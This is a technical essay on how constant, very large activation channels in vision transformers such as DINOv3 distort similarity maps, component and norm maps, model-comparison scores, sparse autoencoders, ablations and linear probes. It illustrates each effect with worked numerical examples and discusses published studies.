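In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) propose that large activations make a network's output more stable. Many hidden units switch on or off at a threshold, and a large fixed input can keep a unit far enough from its threshold that a small change in the image doesn't flip it. In a tiny vision transformer, zeroing the four largest activations cut accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, and the share of predictions that survived a deliberate attack on the image from 39.8% to 21.9%. Zeroing four random activations changed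 little.

In Fahradyan and colleagues' vision transformer trained on photographs, the large activations were in the CLS token, not in the patches. Their proof also leaves out normalization and requires each hidden unit to give the large channel enough weight. For the token with a channel at 192, that weight would have to exceed a third of the length of the vector formed by the unit's other weights, or about 21 times a typical weight. A gain of 0.01 makes this requirement very unlikely to be met. If the gains inside DINOv3's blocks are tiny, their account would fit its constant channels poorly.

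| Account | What should happen if training prevents the constant | Gains expected inside the blocks | What should make the constant shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling through normalization | Performance falls unless the model can set its scale in another way | Tiny | PreAffine or a gate after normalization |
| By-product of optimization | Performance stays the same if the penalty spares ordinary values | Tiny or ordinary | A different optimizer or a lower learning rate |
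| Bias for attention | Performance falls unless attention has its own learned offset | Large enough for attention to read the channel | Registers or a learned key and value |
| Distance from nonlinearities | The model becomes easier to fool with small changes to the image | Large enough for the MLP to read the channel | No clear prediction |

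## How a constant distorts similarity, norm and component maps

Whatever maintains DINOv3's constants, they complicate comparisons of the model's raw tokens. Most such comparisons are shown as a map of each patch's similarity to a chosen patch, a colour map of the main directions of variation, or a map of patch norms. The effect differs between these maps and depends on whether the channel is truly constant or fluctuates by a few percent, which is unknown for DINOv3.

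The examples here reuse the token from the previous section, which has one channel at an invented value of 192 and 4,095 others with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They apply to features taken before the final layer normalization, because its small learned gain shrinks the constant.

### Similarity maps

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose two patches share a constant c in one channel. Their remaining channels have the squared length E in each patch and a cosine of ρ with each other. Then

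cos = (c² + ρE) / (c² + E)

With c = 192 and E = 4,095, the constant adds 36,864 to the dot product. The cosine similarity is then 36,864/40,959, or 0.90, for two unrelated patches (ρ = 0), and 0.95 for two patches whose other channels have a cosine of 0.5.

| Constant | Unrelated patches | Patches with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 192 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
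| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

The map for 192 would be almost uniformly bright on a colour scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting the average token, computed over many images, removes the 192 from both patches and restores the values of 0 and 0.5.

Layer normalization without a learned gain barely lowers the cosine similarity of unrelated patches. Subtracting the token's mean, about 0.05, lowers it from 0.90002 to 0.90000. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the token's length but not its direction, so the cosine stays the same. A gain of 0.01 on the large channel lowers the similarity to 0.001.

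The final normalization isn't always the better choice. When Siméoni and colleagues tested how well various models match points between images, some models did badly with it, so they scored every model with and without it and reported the higher result. We therefore can't tell from the published scores how much the constant affects raw DINOv3 features in this task.

If all patches are equally strong, the constant doesn't change which patch is most similar to which. The formula is linear in ρ, so it shifts and compresses all similarities alike, and a colour scale stretched to fit the map would hide the problem completely. Methods that use the actual values are more vulnerable. For object discovery, Siméoni and colleagues connect patches whose similarity exceeds a threshold, trying thresholds from 0 to 0.4. In the example, all similarities lie between 0.8 and 1, so any of these thresholds would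 connect all the patches to each other.

Their video tracking test has a similar weak point. Each patch takes its label from the most similar patches in earlier frames, and a temperature setting controls how much the best matches count. If the weights follow the usual formula, exp(similarity/temperature), then at 0.2, one of the temperatures they tried, the constant reduces the weight of a patch with ρ = 0.5 from 12 times that of an unrelated patch to only 1.3 times. A lower temperature would compensate.

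When patches differ in strength, even an exact constant can change their ranking. Suppose patch A has the same content as the reference patch at twice the strength, while patch B has the reference's strength but a ρ of only 0.7. Without the constant, A's cosine similarity to the reference is 1 and B's is 0.7. With it, A scores 0.965 and B scores 0.970, so B ranks first. As the constant grows, the ranking by cosine similarity approaches the ranking by Euclidean distance in the other channels, which doesn't distinguish differences in strength from differences in content.

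### High similarity in published measurements

A shared component can produce very high similarities in real models. Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers*, compared tokens from 64 photographs in a middle layer of SigLIP, a model trained on images with captions. The tokens with the largest activations had an average cosine of 0.89 between images, while ordinary tokens averaged 0.26. By the formula above, a shared component with about eight times the squared length of the rest would produce 0.89. This result fits the formula, but the high similarity was measured in a few outlier tokens, so it does not establish that SigLIP has a constant in every patch.

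A constant vector shared by all patches can also raise their average cosine, which can be mistaken for a loss of diversity. *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification* (2021) reports that the average absolute cosine between patches rises with depth in DeiT-Base24, a vision transformer trained with labels, and exceeds 0.7 after the last layer. It interprets this as a loss of diversity that limits what the model can extract from an image. A single shared vector that made up 70% of each patch's squared length would give the same average, even if the patches were otherwise unrelated. Repeating the measurement after subtracting the average token would distinguish between the two explanations.

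The largest published improvement comes from diffusion transformers, where Gan and colleagues found channels that are large in every patch. They used the features to find corresponding points on objects in two images, by cosine similarity. On SPair-71k, a standard test for this task, they measured the share of points matched correctly:

| Features from Flux | Correct matches (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw | 29.9 |
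| After the model's own adaptive layer normalization | 65.3 |
| After also setting the remaining large channels to zero | 67.1 |

Gan and colleagues blame the large channels for the poor raw result. But adaptive normalization also rescales and shifts every other channel by amounts that the model computes from the timestep and the text. When they computed these amounts from the text alone, accuracy fell to 20.3%, below that of the raw features, so normalization by itself was not enough.

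A second test also suggests that suppressing a constant accounted for only part of the benefit. Gan and colleagues trained a segmentation head on the Flux features, and adaptive normalization raised its mIoU on ADE20K from 43.8 to 53.6. A trained head can learn to ignore a constant, so much of this gain probably came from rescaling the other channels.

### Component maps

A component map shows the first three directions of a principal component analysis as red, green and blue. The analysis normally starts by subtracting the average patch, which is called centring. Without centring, which Alasmawi and colleagues skip for their noise image, the analysis ranks directions by their average squared value. In the example, that value is 36,864 for the constant channel and 1 for any other.

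The first component is then almost exactly the constant channel and accounts for 90% of the total squared length. Every patch scores about 192 on it, so one of the map's three colours is nearly uniform. The second and third components still contain real variation.

Centring removes an exact constant, but it doesn't remove fluctuation. If the channel at 192 has a standard deviation of 5% of its average, or 9.6, its variance is about 92, compared with 1 for each of the others. The first component will mostly follow this one channel, even though its variation is small relative to its average. The fluctuation would have to fall to about 0.5% for the channel to have the same variance as the rest.

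When real content changes, many channels change together, which gives it an advantage that this example leaves out. Suppose the difference between object and background moves 400 channels together, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance along their combined direction is about 100, which is more than the large channel's variance. With only 200 such channels, it would be about 50, and the large channel would come first.

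A component map also depends on which patches are included. If the large channel has one value throughout image A and another throughout image B, it will be invisible in a component map of either image alone. If both images are analyzed together, it could dominate the first component and give each image its own uniform tint.

A smooth, plausible-looking component may be unrelated to the image's content. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) found individual output channels in DINO models and MAE that form almost pure gradients across the image, whatever it contains. If such a channel also had a large variance, the first component would show its gradient.

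In the base-sized DINOv3, at least some of the leading components carry content. When Jia and colleagues reconstructed images from subsets of the features, the top 192 components preserved the objects and their structure, while the lowest 192 produced blurry noise. But one or two components that followed an uninformative channel could easily go unnoticed among 192. They would distort a map of the first three components much more.

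### Norm maps

A shared constant makes patches look more equal in strength than they are. For example, if the ordinary channels of three patches have half, one and two times their normal strength, the patches' norms are 32, 64 and 128 without the constant and 195, 202 and 231 with it. The largest norm is then only 19% larger than the smallest, instead of four times as large.

A small fluctuation in the large channel can outweigh these differences. If that channel drops by 5% in a patch of normal strength, the norm falls from 202 to 193. Halving all 4,095 other channels lowers it only to 195. A map of norms could therefore mostly show variation in that one channel.

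A constant would make extreme outliers look milder in a norm map, though they would still be visible. In the largest DINOv2, high-norm patches have an average norm of 434 and ordinary ones 57.6, a ratio of 7.5. If every patch also had a constant of 192 in a separate channel, the norms would be about 475 and 200, and the ratio would fall to 2.4. Someone who defined outliers by their ratio to the median norm might then miss some.

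### Nearest neighbours

Euclidean distance depends only on differences, so a channel with exactly the same value in two patches adds nothing to the distance between them. A true constant therefore does not affect nearest-neighbour search by Euclidean distance, though it can affect search by cosine similarity.

Fluctuation in a large channel also affects which patches are chosen as neighbours, because that choice depends on how much the distance varies from pair to pair. In the example, the 4,095 ordinary channels add 8,190 on average to the squared distance between two unrelated patches, while a large channel with 5% fluctuation adds only 184. But if all channels are independent and normally distributed, the ordinary channels' total contribution has a standard deviation of about 181, compared with 261 for the large channel. The large channel therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the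 variance in squared distance between unrelated patches.

At 5%, the fluctuation would mainly scramble the order of poor matches. Good matches would survive, because a patch with ρ = 0.5 is closer to the reference by about 4,100 in squared distance, far more than the large channel usually adds. At 20%, the fluctuation's average contribution would be 16 times as large, about 2,900, and it could hide good matches as well.

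Vanyan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, found a severe case in MAE. They labelled patches of street scenes by copying the label of the nearest patch in a small training set. A few of MAE's 768 channels had far higher variance than the rest, so the team removed the channels with the highest variance and tried again:

| Channels removed | mIoU with nearest neighbour (%) |
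|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 17.0 |
| 200 | 29.5 |

Removing the 10 channels with the highest variance did not hurt a trained linear classifier, which suggests that they added little for this task. Removing more than 200 made both the classifier and nearest-neighbour search worse. In the original DINO, the variances were much more even, and nearest-neighbour search worked about as well as a linear classifier. Ranking channels by variance would not find an exactly constant channel, so this result applies only to channels with large fluctuations.

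*AutoRASOR* (Zhang, Taha and colleagues, 2026) uses a small DINOv3 to decide where an electron microscope should zoom in. The system divides each image into 196 patches and repeatedly selects the patch with the greatest cosine distance from those already chosen. An exact constant would shrink all distances by the same factor and leave the choices unchanged, provided the patches' features had equal norms. A large channel that varies between patches could send the microscope to patches that differ mainly in that channel. The system uses features from layer 5 because similarities in later layers depended more on position.

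### Similarity scores between models

Researchers also compare whole models, or two layers of one model, by running the same images through both. A common score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the two sets of features, with one row per patch and one column per channel, after subtracting each column's average. The linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets of features differ only by a rotation and an overall scale. It approaches 0 for unrelated features, given enough patches.

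Without centring, two unrelated models would have a CKA score of almost exactly 1 if each had a constant channel at 192. Centring removes the constants and brings the score close to 0, but a channel that fluctuates can still dominate because the formula squares the variances. A variance of 92 becomes about 8,500, roughly twice the total for the 4,095 ordinary channels.

If the large channels of two models fluctuate in the same way, perhaps because both follow position, while all their other channels are unrelated, the CKA is 0.67. If the large channels are unrelated but the other 4,095 channels agree perfectly, the CKA is only 0.33. The pair that agrees in a single channel therefore scores twice as high. These scores assume independent channels, and coordinated changes across many channels would reduce the large channel's influence.

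### Dominant dimensions in language models

The best measurements of these effects come from language models. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied four models with 768 channels each and called the channels that dominate their similarities "rogue dimensions". They split the cosine of two vectors u and v into one term per channel:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Averaging each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens gives the channel's share of the average similarity. A channel, like the constant in the patch example, can have a large share without affecting which pairs look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the channels with the largest shares and measured how much of the original variation in cosine similarity the remaining channels explained.

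| Model and layer | Average cosine | Largest channel's share of the average | Variation explained without that channel | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.64 | 28% | 97% | 35% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.88 | 97% | 3% | 2% |

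The largest channel in GPT-2's last layer behaves mostly like a constant. It supplies three-quarters of the average cosine similarity, but removing it leaves most of the differences in similarity between pairs. In XLNet, one channel supplies almost all of both the average and the differences. Its mean is 180, while the other channels have a standard deviation of 0.77. If its value were 180 in every token, the average cosine similarity would be about 0.99. The measured average is 0.88, which is consistent with the channel varying widely.

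A single channel also dominated Euclidean distance in XLNet. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the channel with the highest variance, distances between the remaining parts of the vectors explained essentially none of the variation in the original distances.

They then compared the models' similarities with human judgements of how alike two words are. Subtracting the average token improved the agreement in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three channels still accounted for most of the variation. Also dividing each channel by its standard deviation gave the best results overall.

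The correction also overturned the conclusion that the last layers of language models become specialized for the training task. Earlier studies had inferred this because those layers matched human judgements poorly, but after the correction the later layers did about as well as the middle ones, if not better. DINOv3's tracking and point matching also get slightly worse towards the output, so those tests would be worth repeating with the constant removed.

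A channel's influence on similarity also poorly predicted its importance to the model. Setting the dominant channels to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the predicted words. The parallel with DINOv3 is limited, because the dominant channels in the language models responded strongly to full stops and to the first token of a text, whereas DINOv3's are large in all patches.

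Later work extended the measurements to images. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) found high average cosines in some layers of nearly every model tested, including the vision models BEiT and DeiT, though an ordinary vision transformer had low values throughout. Its title attributes the effect to self-attention in general, while Timkey and van Schijndel attribute it to a few channels. Distinguishing between these accounts requires breaking the average cosine down by channel. An earlier version, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), suggests that batch normalization partly protects some convolutional networks from the effect by removing the average, which is consistent with the result of mean subtraction in the patch example.

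### Why Gram anchoring addresses a different problem

DINOv3's similarity maps also deteriorated during training, which a constant doesn't explain well. Siméoni and colleagues found that segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps, although image classification kept improving. The similarity maps were still smooth and well localized at 200,000 steps, but by 600,000 steps more irrelevant patches had become highly similar to the reference patch.

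Gram anchoring counters this by adding the loss

L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Here X_S holds the current model's patch vectors, scaled to length one, and X_G holds those of an earlier checkpoint. Each entry of X_S X_Sᵀ is the cosine between two patch vectors, so the loss preserves the earlier similarities but lets the vectors themselves change. Segmentation mIoU on ADE20K rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the earlier checkpoint received images at twice the resolution.

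The maps became noisier, with some irrelevant patches rising more than others, whereas a growing constant would have raised all similarities together and made the maps brighter and flatter. The segmentation scores are stronger evidence that a constant alone doesn't explain the change. They fell on Siméoni and colleagues' standard test, which applies the final layer normalization, then batch normalization, and then a trained linear layer. Because of the batch normalization, a constant in the output can't lower the score by itself.

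The two problems could still interact. The Gram loss, if computed on raw features, would penalize any growth of the constant since the earlier checkpoint. Subtracting the average patch feature from the features of both early and late checkpoints before drawing the maps would separate the two problems, because any remaining noise could not come from the constant.

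## How a constant misleads readings of neurons, learned features and ablations

A constant channel can distort cosine similarity and principal components, which combine all the channels of a token. It can also distort the results when interpretability researchers read single channels, learn new features from the activations, or change part of the network and measure the effect. The examples again use a token with one channel at an invented value of 192 and 4,095 others with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

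### Single channels

Sorting channels by activation is the simplest way to find which ones respond to an image, but in the example this puts the constant channel first for a dog, a car and a blank wall. Subtracting each channel's average over many images and dividing by its standard deviation before sorting fixes this. A channel then ranks high only if its value is unusually high for that channel.

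Researchers also pick a channel and look at the images where it is highest. Suppose the constant channel has a standard deviation of 1 and we sort 1,000 images by it. The top nine would have values of about 194.4 to 195.2, less than 2% above the average. If several of them happen to show a bright sky, a researcher could easily conclude that the channel detects sky. Printing the values beside the images, and adding images from the middle and bottom of the range, would show how small the differences are.

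Automatic labels have the same weakness. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to caption the nine patches that most activated each learned feature. Such a model can find a description for almost any nine patches, so the labels need to be tested on new images.

Nalagatla (2026), in *Bag of Dims*, a study from Amazon, reads features from single channels by their sign alone. For a category such as cats, let p be the share of cat images in which a channel is positive and q the share among all other images. The channel's score is

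(1 + |p − q|) / 2

A perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.5. A channel at 192 is positive in every image, so p and q are both 1 and it scores 0.5. This method therefore ignores constant channels. It would also give 0.5 to a channel that was always 193 for cats and 191 for everything else, because both values are positive.

Nalagatla applied the method to the CLS tokens of the base-sized DINOv2 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In nine of 12 broad categories, at least one channel scored above 0.70, which is easy to exceed by chance in the smaller categories. With only 13 cat photographs, for example, the best of 768 channels would typically reach about 0.71 by chance if each were positive half the time. The best channel for cats scored 0.78.

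For language models, Nalagatla also searched for features without using labels. The search starts from one token, finds the 20 others whose signs agree with it most, and keeps the channels in which all 20 have the same sign. A channel that is always positive would become part of every feature. Nalagatla therefore subtracts each channel's average before taking signs, to keep what the paper calls "broadcast" dimensions from dominating the search. The drawback is that a channel that varies by a thousandth of its average then counts as much as any other.

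*Bag of Dims* also plots every channel's value at every layer. Twenty different prompts to a language model produced the same widening envelope. The envelope describes the channels as a group and could look the same for two prompts even if many channels had swapped values, so its resemblance to a constant signal does not show that individual channels are constant. Randomly initialized models, including an untrained copy of DINOv2, produce a similar envelope, and training makes it lopsided and uneven. Finding constant channels requires computing each channel's average and variation separately.

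### Constants in sparse autoencoders

Many researchers doubt that single channels are the right units, because one channel often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder looks for better units by rewriting each token x as a sum of a few learned directions:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction, or feature, and each z is its activation, which can't be negative. The encoder computes the activations, and all but a few are zero for any one token. The decoder adds the same bias b for every token. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² and also pushes most activations to zero.

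In the example, the constant accounts for 90% of the token's squared length, so an autoencoder that leaves it out has a large error. The bias can supply the 192 without using any features. Without a bias, features have to supply it, and the easiest solution is one feature that is on for every token. That feature would have the largest activation in every image, and its top images would be as uninformative as those of the constant channel. If the autoencoder allows only eight active features per token, the constant feature would also leave only seven for everything else.

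A bias that starts at zero may not learn the constant. With the Adam optimizer and a learning rate of 0.0002, the bias moves by about 0.0002 per step and would need almost a million steps to reach 192. A feature can reach 192 much faster, because its encoder weight also changes by about 0.0002 per step but is multiplied by an input of 192. Once the feature supplies the constant, the error no longer pushes the bias towards it. Starting the bias at the average token prevents this.

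**Scaling the inputs.** Autoencoders are easier to train when their inputs have a standard size, but not every way of scaling the inputs deals with a constant.

Varma and colleagues divide all activations by a single number, chosen so that the average squared length is 1. In the example, this reduces the constant from 192 to about 0.95, which a bias could reach in roughly 4,700 steps at the same learning rate. But the constant still makes up 90% of the squared length, leaving only 0.1 for all the other channels together. A sparsity penalty tuned for inputs of length 1 would therefore weigh about three times as heavily on the features that describe the image.

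Dividing each token by its own length is riskier. If the ordinary channels have half, one and two times their normal strength, the constant becomes 0.99, 0.95 and 0.83 respectively. Because it now varies between tokens, no single bias can remove it. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which applies autoencoders to models that control robots, avoids this by subtracting a learned bias before scaling each vector. This works as long as the learned bias includes the constant.

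*D-Scope* (2026) compares autoencoders trained on diffusion transformers with and without subtracting the average. For an autoencoder with a penalty on the size of its activations, subtracting the average raised the share of features in use from 10.3% to 46.3%. Explained variance alone would not have shown this improvement, since it fell slightly, from 96.2% to 95.5%. Another autoencoder, which always kept the 64 largest activations, used 97% of its features without the subtraction and 100% with it, so the benefit depends heavily on the type of autoencoder.

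**Measuring the fit.** Explained variance can look high for trivial reasons. Three formulas are possible, where μ is the average token:

- **Uncentred:** 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖², with both terms averaged over tokens
- **Centred on both sides:** 1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)
- **Error against variance:** 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − μ‖², again with averages

The example token gives very different results:

| What the autoencoder reproduces | Uncentred | Centred on both sides | Error against variance |
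|---|---|---|---|
| Only the average token | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| The average and half of the remaining variance | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Everything except the constant | 10% | 100% | −800% |

An autoencoder that has learned nothing about images can still get a high uncentred score. Centring on both sides corrects this, but the score then doesn't reflect a wrong bias, because subtracting averages also removes a constant error. Only the third formula detects both problems.

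**What published vision autoencoders do.** *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained autoencoders on every layer of a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2. Each autoencoder has a learned bias, which is subtracted before the encoder and added back after the decoder. The study uses the uncentred formula and accepts an autoencoder that leaves less than 15% unexplained. In the example, the average token alone would leave 10% unexplained and therefore pass. The study also scales the inputs to zero mean and unit variance. This removes the constant if each channel is scaled over the dataset. If each token is scaled over its channels, as in layer normalization, the constant stays and the score remains inflated.

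Varma and colleagues also use a bias on both sides, and they centre their score for DINOv2 on both sides. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) uses the same kind of shared bias for CLIP. In principle, all these designs can absorb a constant, although a learned bias may not reach the average if it starts from a poor value.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a dictionary of 32,000 features for the base-sized DINOv2 with registers. Its formula has no bias term, and every direction must be a weighted average of real activations. If every token has 192 in some channel, every direction also has 192 in that channel, and the decoder can reproduce this value only if a token's feature activations add up to about 1. The constant would then be spread over all features instead of appearing as one feature that is always on, and the feature activations would behave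 like proportions.

DINOv2 probably has no dominant constant in the activations that Fel and colleagues used, unless they subtracted it beforehand. A constant with 90% of the squared length would give unrelated directions a cosine of about 0.9. But Fel and colleagues found that most directions were nearly perpendicular and that some pairs, such as those for white and black shirts, were nearly opposite. Two directions that share a large positive entry can't be opposites. This evidence doesn't apply to DINOv3, which has a different training recipe.

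Fel and colleagues' dictionary does contain smaller constants. One feature is active on the CLS token in every image and on no other token. They link it to the CLS token's position vector and compare it to an ID. Three other features encode position and are weakly active on very many tokens. Subtracting a separate average for each token type and position before training the dictionary would probably remove most of this signal.

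A feature can cover nearly a whole image and still depend on what the image contains. Fel and colleagues describe "Elsewhere" features, which are active everywhere except on a particular object, such as a rabbit, but only when that object is in the image. Such a feature could look constant in a single activation map. Comparing many images, with and without the object, would show whether the feature depends on it.

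*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains autoencoders on patches from layer 8 of DINOv2 and adds a bypass with one extra coefficient. It compares this bypass with a random one that also has one extra coefficient, since the added coefficient alone could account for an improvement. The same control would be useful for constant channels.

### Zeroing, averaging and shuffling registers

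Features and channels that respond to something interesting may not affect the model's output. Ablation tests this by overwriting an activation and measuring how the output changes, but the result depends on the replacement value. The best evidence from DINO models is in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026), which studied the four register tokens of DINOv2 and DINOv3.

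They replaced the registers after every block in four ways:

- **Zeroing:** Every value becomes zero.
- **Mean substitution:** The registers receive their averages at that layer, computed over 5,000 ImageNet images.
- **Matched noise:** The registers receive random numbers with the same mean and variance in each channel as the real values.
- **Shuffling:** The registers are swapped between images, separately at each layer.

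They then tested the final features on ImageNet classification, segmentation of photographs from Pascal VOC, and matching patches between two altered versions of a photograph. The results for the base-sized models, in percent, were:

| Registers | DINOv2: classification | DINOv2: matching | DINOv2: segmentation | DINOv3: classification | DINOv3: matching | DINOv3: segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
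| Unchanged | 74.5 | 71.2 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 77.1 | 83.4 |
| Zero | 55.2 | 63.3 | 64.1 | 36.8 | 61.3 | 59.6 |
| Mean | 74.5 | 70.4 | 72.7 | 73.4 | 76.6 | 83.3 |
| Matched noise | 74.3 | 70.4 | 72.6 | 73.4 | 76.5 | 83.4 |
| Shuffled | 74.7 | 70.5 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 83.4 |

Zeroing the registers lowered DINOv3's classification accuracy by 36.5 points and its segmentation score by 23.8 points. The other three replacements also destroy or scramble the registers' information about each image, but they changed no score by more than 0.8 points. The small models showed the same pattern. The large drops from zeroing therefore don't show that this information is vital.

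Parodi and colleagues also zeroed four randomly chosen patches, which lowered DINOv3's accuracy by only 2.3 points, so the damage comes from zeroing registers in particular. The averages don't need to be precise, since computing them from 100 images instead of 5,000 changed the small models' accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

Zeroing the registers does so much damage because their values vary around averages that can be far from zero, and a token of all zeros never occurs in normal use. Layer normalization has nothing to scale in such a token, so it outputs only its learned offset, and the attention branch gets the same input from all four registers. In the base-sized DINOv3, the CLS token normally gives 30.6% of its attention in the last layer to the registers, so a large part of its input changes. The next block receives these altered tokens along with newly zeroed registers, and the errors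 build up.

Parodi and colleagues measured this build-up with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for two identical attention patterns. In the last layer of the base-sized DINOv3, the divergence was 0.183 after zeroing and 0.002 after mean substitution.

**Limits of the result.** In DINOv3, the milder replacements hardly changed the patches. The cosine between original and altered patches was 0.998 or 0.999 in the small model, so we would expect segmentation to stay nearly the same. DINOv2 provides a stronger test because its patches changed more (0.95 to 0.96), and they still performed as well. A large constant shared by all patches could also keep the cosine high even when the patches changed, though the final layer normalization had probably shrunk any such constant before the measurement.

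The classifier reads the CLS token at the end of the network, so if that token is the same for every image, no classifier can do better than chance. Replacing the CLS token by its average therefore reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Parodi and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the CLS token carries image-specific content, but the result is less informative than it looks.

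They also report that DINOv3's patches occupy fewer effective dimensions than DINOv2's, 4.0 against 13.5 in the small models. A shared constant could contribute to the difference. In the example, 196 unrelated patches would have an effective dimension close to 196 without the constant and about 2.3 with it. Repeating the measurement after subtracting the average patch would test this explanation.

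Varma and colleagues replaced registers by averages in the small DINOv2 and got a conflicting result. Replacing one register lowered the similarity between original and altered representations by about 0.01, but replacing a second lowered it by about 0.50. When Parodi and colleagues replaced all four registers after every block of the same model, the patches kept a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the originals. Varma and colleagues don't specify whether each register received its own average. If they used one average for all four, that average could have been unlike any real register, which is also the problem with replacing registers by zeros.

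Their ablation of learned features raises a similar problem. When they rewrote the registers with a sparse autoencoder, similarity fell by 48.2% with the five most active features removed and by 47.1% with the five least active removed, so the choice of features hardly mattered. One likely cause of the drop is that the autoencoder reproduced registers poorly, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the originals. Replacing the registers with the reconstruction without removing any features would show how much damage the rewriting itself does. But the autoencoder for high-norm patches was about as inaccurate and caused almost no drop, so the model must also be sensitive to changes in its registers.

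### From registers to constant channels

Nobody has published the same set of replacements for DINOv3's constant channels. A register is a single token whose content reaches other tokens only through attention, whereas a constant channel is part of every patch and goes directly into each patch's output. We can therefore only infer that the lesson from registers applies to these channels. In the closest direct test, replacing CLIP's massive activations with zeros also did harm, while replacing them with their averages did not.

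In the example, the channel has an average of 192 and a standard deviation of 9.6, so zero is 20 standard deviations below the average. Setting the channel to zero also makes the other channels about three times as large after the next normalization. A drop in accuracy could therefore come from the lost information, the lost offset or the changed scale. Setting the channel to its average of 192 removes only the information.

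Several treatments together can separate these causes:

| Treatment of the channel | Constant part | Variation between images |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it unchanged | Kept | Kept |
| Replace it by its average | Kept | Removed |
| Swap its values between images | Kept | Taken from the wrong image |
| Subtract its average | Removed | Kept |
| Set it to zero | Removed | Removed |

If performance falls only when the constant is removed, the channel works as an offset or sets the scale. If performance falls when the average replaces the real values, the network uses the variation. Using the average can also mislead, because the channel may never take that value. For example, a channel that is always either 150 or 234 can average 192. Swapping values between images avoids this problem, but the swapped value may not fit the token's other channels.

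*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* replaces a learned feature with its median over the dataset. This removes a feature that is usually off, because its median is zero. But a feature that is always on has a median close to its usual value, so the network keeps its constant.

### Linear probes and attribution

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on frozen activations to learn what information the activations contain. The best possible probe can cancel an exact constant with its offset, but the constant can prevent training from finding that probe.

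Suppose we train a probe with squared error and plain gradient descent. The curvature of the error along each weight equals the average squared value of that channel, which is 36,864 for the constant channel and 1 for the others. The constant channel makes training unstable unless the learning rate stays below 2/36,864, or about 0.00005. At that rate, an ordinary weight takes about 18,000 steps to cover 63% of the distance to its best value. If we subtract each channel's average first, a few steps are enough. The original problem is called ill-conditioned, and it affects optimizers such as Adam less.

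Most probes also penalize large weights, which treats channels unequally. If the large channel fluctuates with a standard deviation of 9.6, its weight can be about a tenth of an ordinary channel's weight and have the same effect on the score. The squared penalty is then 92 times smaller, so a probe will tend to use the large channel when an ordinary channel has the same information. The small weight could also make the channel look unimportant. Dividing each channel by its standard deviation makes the penalty and the weights comparable across channels.

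Ro and colleagues provide evidence that the form of the features can limit a probe's accuracy. They divided CLIP's learned features into two groups by how much each feature's activation map changed when they shifted the image crop by one patch. They then subtracted one group at a time and trained a new probe on what was left. For the largest model, ImageNet accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.1% without the unstable features and to 82.9% without the stable ones. Subtracting something computed from the activations can't add information about the image, so the remaining information must have become easier for the probe to use.

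**The choice of baseline.** Attribution methods divide a model's score among its inputs, and they need a reference point to compare the inputs with. For a linear probe, the contribution of a channel is

w (x − x₀)

where w is the weight, x the activation and x₀ the baseline. Many methods use zero. Suppose the large channel has a weight of 0.05 and a value of 195 in some image. With a baseline of zero, it contributes 9.75 and probably tops the list. With its average of 192 as the baseline, it contributes 0.15. The first number includes 9.6 that every other image also receives, which can't explain why this image got a higher score than another. As Parodi and colleagues point out, zero ablation has the same reference-point problem.

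Fel and colleagues rank the features for each task by average activation times weight, which they note gives the same result as several standard attribution methods with a baseline of zero. A feature with a constant activation of 5 and a weight of 0.2 gets an importance of 1. A feature with a weight of 1 that activates at 20 on 1% of tokens and is zero on the rest gets 0.2. The constant feature ranks higher, although it can't be used to distinguish any two images. Using each feature's average activation as the baseline doesn't fix the ranking, because positive and negative differences then cancel and every feature gets an average importance of zero. Multiplying the weight by the feature's standard deviation would work better, giving 0 for the constant feature and about 2 for the other.

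### When a nearly constant channel matters

Deleting every channel that hardly varies, in order to remove constants, can also remove useful information. Suppose a channel averages 192.5 for animals and 191.5 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group. It varies by only about 0.3% of its average, yet it separates the two groups almost perfectly. Subtracting the channel's average removes the constant and keeps this signal.

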